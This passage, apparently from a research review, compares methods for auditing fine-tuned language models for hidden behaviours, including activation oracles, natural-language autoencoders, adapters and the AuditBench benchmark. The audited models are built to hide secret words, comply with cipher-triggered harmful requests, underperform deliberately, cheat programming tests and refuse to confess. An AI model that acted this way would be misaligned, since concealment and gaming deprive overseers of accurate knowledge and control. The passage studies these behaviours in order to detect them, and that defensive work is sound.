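The adapters also worked on some models that other researchers had designed. One was a Llama version of the model with a hidden motive that NLAs had helped to audit. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it never reported trying to exploit reward models. Nine other models complied with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter's reports revealed the compliance at least once for seven of them but never mentioned the cipher, so they again left out the condition that triggered the behaviour.

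Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports: the adapters tend to report behaviours from the training set even on models that have none of them. In a test for deliberate underperformance, the adapter reported something like this in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform and 15.8% of responses from models with other faults. A single report is therefore weak evidence, although the difference in rates could help an auditor choose which models to examine more closely.

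The adapters also had a milder form of the activation oracles' blind spot. They reported a behaviour 8–10% of the time when it was already present in the model used to train them, compared with 22–26% when it was added afterwards.

### Four methods on the same models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared ADL with an activation oracle, an NLA and an agent that could only question the models. The three models were versions of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Training on such advice also makes models misbehave more generally. The oracle and the NLA received differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. An agent turned each method's output into a description, which a grader scored from 1 to 5.

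| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent that could only question the models sent up to five prompts, while the others sent none, so the activations provided information that a few questions did not. ADL had the highest average even though it needs no training, unlike the oracle and the NLA. But three models are too few for a firm ranking. The oracle came first on financial advice but third on medical advice, where the NLA almost matched ADL.

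On this scale, a 2 means that the description identified either the subject or the bad advice, and higher grades require both. The NLA averaged 2.67, partly because its descriptions usually open with a label for the style of the text, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". These labels appeared in nearly all the descriptions, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some. The agent treated the most frequent element as the main finding, so the description that the grader scored rarely included the harmful advice.

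Style labels probably help an NLA reconstruct ordinary activations, which is what it is trained to do. In a comparison of two models, however, the labels can be something the verbalizer routinely produces, unrelated to the fine-tuning. An agent that also had descriptions of other fine-tuned models could discount whatever appeared in all of them. The NLA's grade therefore depends on both how much information its descriptions contain and how well the agent separates relevant details from routine ones.

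### Secret words and the words of other models

An NLA trained on whole activations might not be able to describe a difference between two of them, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", then looked for "queen" in the description. Across 30,176 such combinations, the descriptions included the target word 80–87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never included the subtracted word. When they kept only cases where the added word alone never led to the target, the rate was still 77–82%.

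They then tested models that hide a secret word, using 20 versions of each of four language models. The descriptions of activation differences revealed most of these words, and did so most reliably at tokens before the user's message, such as the system prompt and the markers around it. The activations at these tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor would not need to think of a revealing prompt or even let the model write anything.

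An NLA that often mentions common nouns will sometimes name a secret word by chance. As a control, the researchers counted how often the descriptions of each model contained the other models' secret words. Most secret words appeared much more often in descriptions of the model that was hiding them. The main exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". The NLA mentioned these for nearly every model, so its apparent success with them is weak evidence that it detected the hidden word.

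The researchers also trained the NLA further on activation differences, rewarding it for naming the correct word as well as for reconstruction. They used six secret-word models for training and tested the result on seven others. For Qwen2.5 7B, descriptions named the right word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%. As a control, the researchers measured how often descriptions mentioned the other models' words. The rate was below 2% in most cases, so much of the improvement was specific to the model under examination rather than a result of the NLA listing more nouns.

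The same training on Gemma 3 12B raised the rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly for words the NLA had already found occasionally. For Qwen, the descriptions also became less likely to mention hints, secrets or other signs of concealment. The reward covered only the word, but an auditor would also want to know that the model was hiding it.

### Size, depth and distance from the original

Training an NLA is expensive, so it would be useful if one NLA could describe every fine-tuned version of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this by measuring how much FVE, the reconstruction score, changed when they gave an NLA activations from a fine-tuned version instead of the original. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

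shift = |fine-tuned activation − original activation|² ÷ typical squared distance of the original model's activations from their average.

The table shows median shifts and average changes in FVE for the secret-word models. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as the original model's activations typically are from their average. Related prompts ask for the secret word, and neutral prompts are plain sentences about topics such as trains and gardens.

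| Original model | Shift, related prompts | Change in FVE, related prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Reconstruction quality fell substantially for Llama, the largest and deepest of the four models, but not for the other three. This could mean that descriptions transfer less well in deeper networks, but it could also reflect the size of the shift, since fine-tuning moved Llama's activations furthest. A reconstructor that ignored the fine-tuning and returned the original model's activation exactly would have an FVE of 1 minus the shift, so a larger shift leaves more for an NLA to get wrong at any depth.

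Qwen2.5-Coder is a clearer comparison because it has the same design and number of layers as Qwen2.5 7B, but its developers trained it on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The NLA for Qwen2.5 7B reconstructed Qwen2.5-Coder's activations so badly that it was unusable, and depth cannot explain this failure. The adapters that describe weight changes had a similar problem when fine-tuning altered all of Qwen3 4B's weights instead of adding a small change, and depth was again the same.

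How far the activations shifted does not fully explain the loss of FVE, though. Gemma 3 27B had a fairly large shift and lost little FVE, and Llama lost almost three times as much FVE per unit of shift as any other model. Llama's depth may be responsible, but its size or the quality of its NLA could be too. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuned models of different depths whose activations have shifted by the same amount.

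The authors recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model. This only requires running both models on the same prompts. An auditor who finds a large shift would know that the descriptions may be unreliable.

### A wider test with planted behaviours

Models that give bad advice or hide a word cover only a small part of what an auditor might need to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess to it.

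An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, with or without an additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. Ten guesses leave considerable room for luck, so an agent that guessed without questioning the model would be a useful baseline.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second language model write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. Tools based on activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did worse overall. None of them subtracted the original model's activations, so the benchmark does not test ADL. Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% with their adapter, which they compare with 53% for the next-best tool. Their result is only one point above the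 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. All 56 models share one architecture, so neither depth nor size can explain the difference. An auditor who tested a method only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

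As with the NLA's style labels, useful evidence did not always lead to a correct description. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and the agents misread this as flattery.

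Some failures may also occur because the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all the Llama versions showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did, but that the strength varied a lot between versions. If a model rarely shows a behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is not good evidence against the auditor's method.

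### Changes that nobody planted

Developers often want to know about side effects, such as whether training a model on customer service conversations has made it more willing to help with fraud. Nobody chooses these effects in advance, so there are no ready-made labels for training an adapter. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) created labels by measuring 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. They scored each version's responses to harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and compared the scores with the original model's.

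Their adapter processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately at each layer. It had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table shows its accuracy on models outside its training set.

| Method | Qwen3, familiar categories | Gemma 3, familiar categories | Qwen3, new categories | Gemma 3, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
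| Always give the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The adapter beat the trivial baseline by seven or eight points in familiar categories. In new categories, the margin was again seven or eight points for Qwen but less than one point for Gemma. Adapters do much better on planted behaviours, but the changes measured here are probably smaller and less distinct than planted ones.

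Yoshida and colleagues also used the adapter to generate longer reports, which a language model compared with ten reference reports based on the models' actual responses. The adapter's reports were much better than those the fine-tuned models produced without it. A stricter baseline would be a report written about a different fine-tuned model, because a general statement that a model has become more willing to comply could fit many of the 213 models.
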